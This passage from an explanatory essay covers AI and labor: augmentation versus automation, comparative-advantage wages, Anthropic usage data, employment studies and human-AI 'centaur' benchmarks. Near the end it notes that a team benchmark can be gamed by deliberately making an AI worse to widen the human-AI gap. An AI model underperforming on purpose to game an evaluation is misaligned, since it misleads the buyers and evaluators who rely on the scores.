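Acemoglu and his colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the US in 2024. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's expertise. Another suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, who can then handle harder problems. It also lets beginners do work that once required experience, which may lower experienced mechanics' pay. A third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which threatens hardly anyone's job because almost nobody does that work yet.

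Pay depends heavily on how scarce a skill is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people safe, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because controllers need years of training. Because a technology that spreads a skill to more people can lower the pay for it, Acemoglu and his colleagues say that only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers.

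The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the US rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Ride-hailing apps probably explain much of both changes, because drivers no longer needed to know the streets. Passengers and new drivers gained, but established drivers lost. Acemoglu and his colleagues don't count the apps as pro-worker. Gans complains that he can't tell from their paper what "pro-worker AI" means, and says he wants technology to improve welfare and make incomes more equal. Ride-hailing might meet that standard.

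Even Brynjolfsson's main example of augmentation is open to dispute. He credits Amazon with reinventing the bookstore rather than merely replacing cashiers with robots. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but Acemoglu and his colleagues observe that most were low-paid, in warehousing and delivery, and that automation now threatens many of them.

### Competition and comparative advantage

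Competition may also remove people from work that they and AI now share. Coey (2026) gives the example of someone who spends half their time programming and half coordinating with colleagues. Halving the coordination time would raise their output by a third. If AI had already cut the programming time to zero, halving the coordination time would double their output. So the faster AI does the rest of a job, the more a company gains by automating whatever still takes human time. Some steps will be hard to automate, for example because customers want to deal with a person, but a company that keeps people only for the workers' benefit may lose business to one that doesn't.

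People can still have useful work if AI becomes better than they are at everything, because of comparative advantage. What matters is how much of one product each partner gives up to make another:

| | Reports per hour | Checks per hour | Reports given up per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |

The AI is 20 times as fast as the person at writing reports and 5 times as fast at checking them. If the person spends an hour writing, the company gets one more report. If the person spends that hour making 8 checks instead, this frees 0.2 hours of the AI's time, enough to write 4 more reports. The person should therefore do the checking, even though the AI is faster at it.

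This doesn't guarantee a good wage. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, the person's hour is worth 20 cents, because the company could get the same 8 checks from the AI for that price. If passing work to the person takes more than 0.2 hours of AI time, the person's help is worth nothing.

Now suppose the AI learns to write 40 reports an hour and each report is still worth 5 cents. An hour of AI time is then worth $2, and the person's hour is worth 40 cents. Better AI has doubled the value of the person's work, so by the economists' definition it complements labor, but nobody in a rich country can live on 40 cents an hour. If the AI had become twice as fast at checking instead, the value of the person's hour would have fallen from 20 cents to 10.

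The wage depends heavily on how scarce AI time is. If AI time cost $200 an hour, the person's work would be worth $40. So people's wages might hold up while computing power is scarce and fall as companies build more of it.

The example also exposes a weakness in the Turing Trap argument. Brynjolfsson assumes that complementing machines makes people indispensable, but the person here is useful but not indispensable, and has almost no bargaining power. To protect their incomes, people in this position would need something besides wages, such as public benefits or part ownership of the machines.

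### How people use AI, and what happens to jobs

Anthropic publishes figures on how people divide work with its Claude models. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", and then provides little or no further input or only asks for simple corrections, such as making an email more casual. Other forms of collaboration count as augmentation, such as asking Claude to explain a topic or check the user's own work.

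*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that 52 percent of use was augmenting, up from 47 percent earlier in 2025. The newer figure comes from a January report (Anthropic, 2026) based on Claude's answers to questions about conversations from November 2025.

The increase doesn't necessarily mean that people are delegating less. The Decoder reports that by February 2026 programming was moving out of the ordinary chat service and into tools such as Claude Code, where users delegate more. People writing a blog post typically go back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, but give it a single prompt in Claude Code. If delegated work moves to other products, the conversations that remain in chat will look more collaborative.

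These labels also describe conversations, not jobs. A translator who hands whole documents to Claude is automating, but may use the time saved to serve more clients. Discussing a contract with Claude for an hour counts as augmenting, even if a lawyer does it instead of hiring a junior colleague. Anthropic found that in conversations about tasks from higher-paid occupations, users took more turns and Claude produced more in each turn. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmenting labor than displacing it. The figures show that users stayed involved, but not how many people an employer will need.

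Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Only 10 percent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 percent chance of losing theirs. The survey doesn't represent workers in general. About 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and people who had already lost work to AI may have had less reason to use Claude.

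*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides more direct evidence from American payroll data. It initially estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The losses were concentrated where Anthropic's data showed more automation than augmentation, so the labels may be informative about employment. The researchers tried to rule out other explanations, such as the end of a hiring boom at technology companies, but could not settle the question without an experiment.

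In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations up to 2024. The two results are compatible, since employers may stop hiring beginners before they cut the pay or hours of existing staff. Both studies also cover a period before AI agents could reliably finish a day's programming alone, so their findings may not hold for later years.

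### Benchmarks for people and AI together

AI developers usually compare models by testing them alone. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) want developers to test people and AI together much more often. They call these tests "centaur evaluations", after the name for human-computer teams in chess, and hope the tests will encourage developers to build systems that augment people.

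The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains how such a test would work. The organizers specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They treat the score as a function *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is how much computing the AI uses and *L* is how many minutes the person spends. They compare *f*(0, *L*) for the person alone, *f*(*K*, 0) for the AI alone and *f*(*K*, *L*) for both together. They can also estimate how much one more minute of human time would add to the score.

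Early results suggest that the model that performs best alone isn't always the best partner. In *CollabSkill* (2026), 93 workers used AI agents on tasks from their own occupations. Claude Code ranked first with these workers, while OpenAI's Codex led on tests of agents working alone. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models write advice for a weaker model on seven work tasks. The model that did the tasks best on its own failed to give the best advice on five of them, and only one model's advice was better on average than no advice. But no people took part in this second study, and a person might have ignored bad advice that the weaker model followed.

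In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested 45 programmers on problems meant to require both a person and an AI. People solved 19 percent alone and 31 percent with AI, while the AI alone solved under 1 percent. The researchers kept only problems that the AI models of mid-2025 nearly always failed, so the AI's low score reflects how they chose the problems. They acknowledge that better models may solve some of these problems without help. Such a test can measure what people add at one moment, but its designers have to keep finding new problems as models improve.

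Testing AI systems with people is slow and expensive, and the results vary with the participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing AI alone for quick screening, using simulated people to try out designs, and saving real participants mainly for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably show too little bias and fatigue. They also suggest testing participants without AI before and after a session to see how their skills change.

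The proposal has a more serious problem with incentives. An AI that does the whole job can also earn a high team score if its partner just accepts its answers. Organizers could instead reward how much the team outscores the AI alone, but a developer could widen that gap by making the AI worse. Publishing all three scores would help buyers notice either trick, but companies that want to save on wages could use the same scores to decide whom to replace.

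A team score also can't show whether a tool is good for workers. The imaginary tool that guides untrained people through aircraft repairs would do very well on a test of how much AI helps beginners, but would also destroy the value of a trained mechanic's skill.
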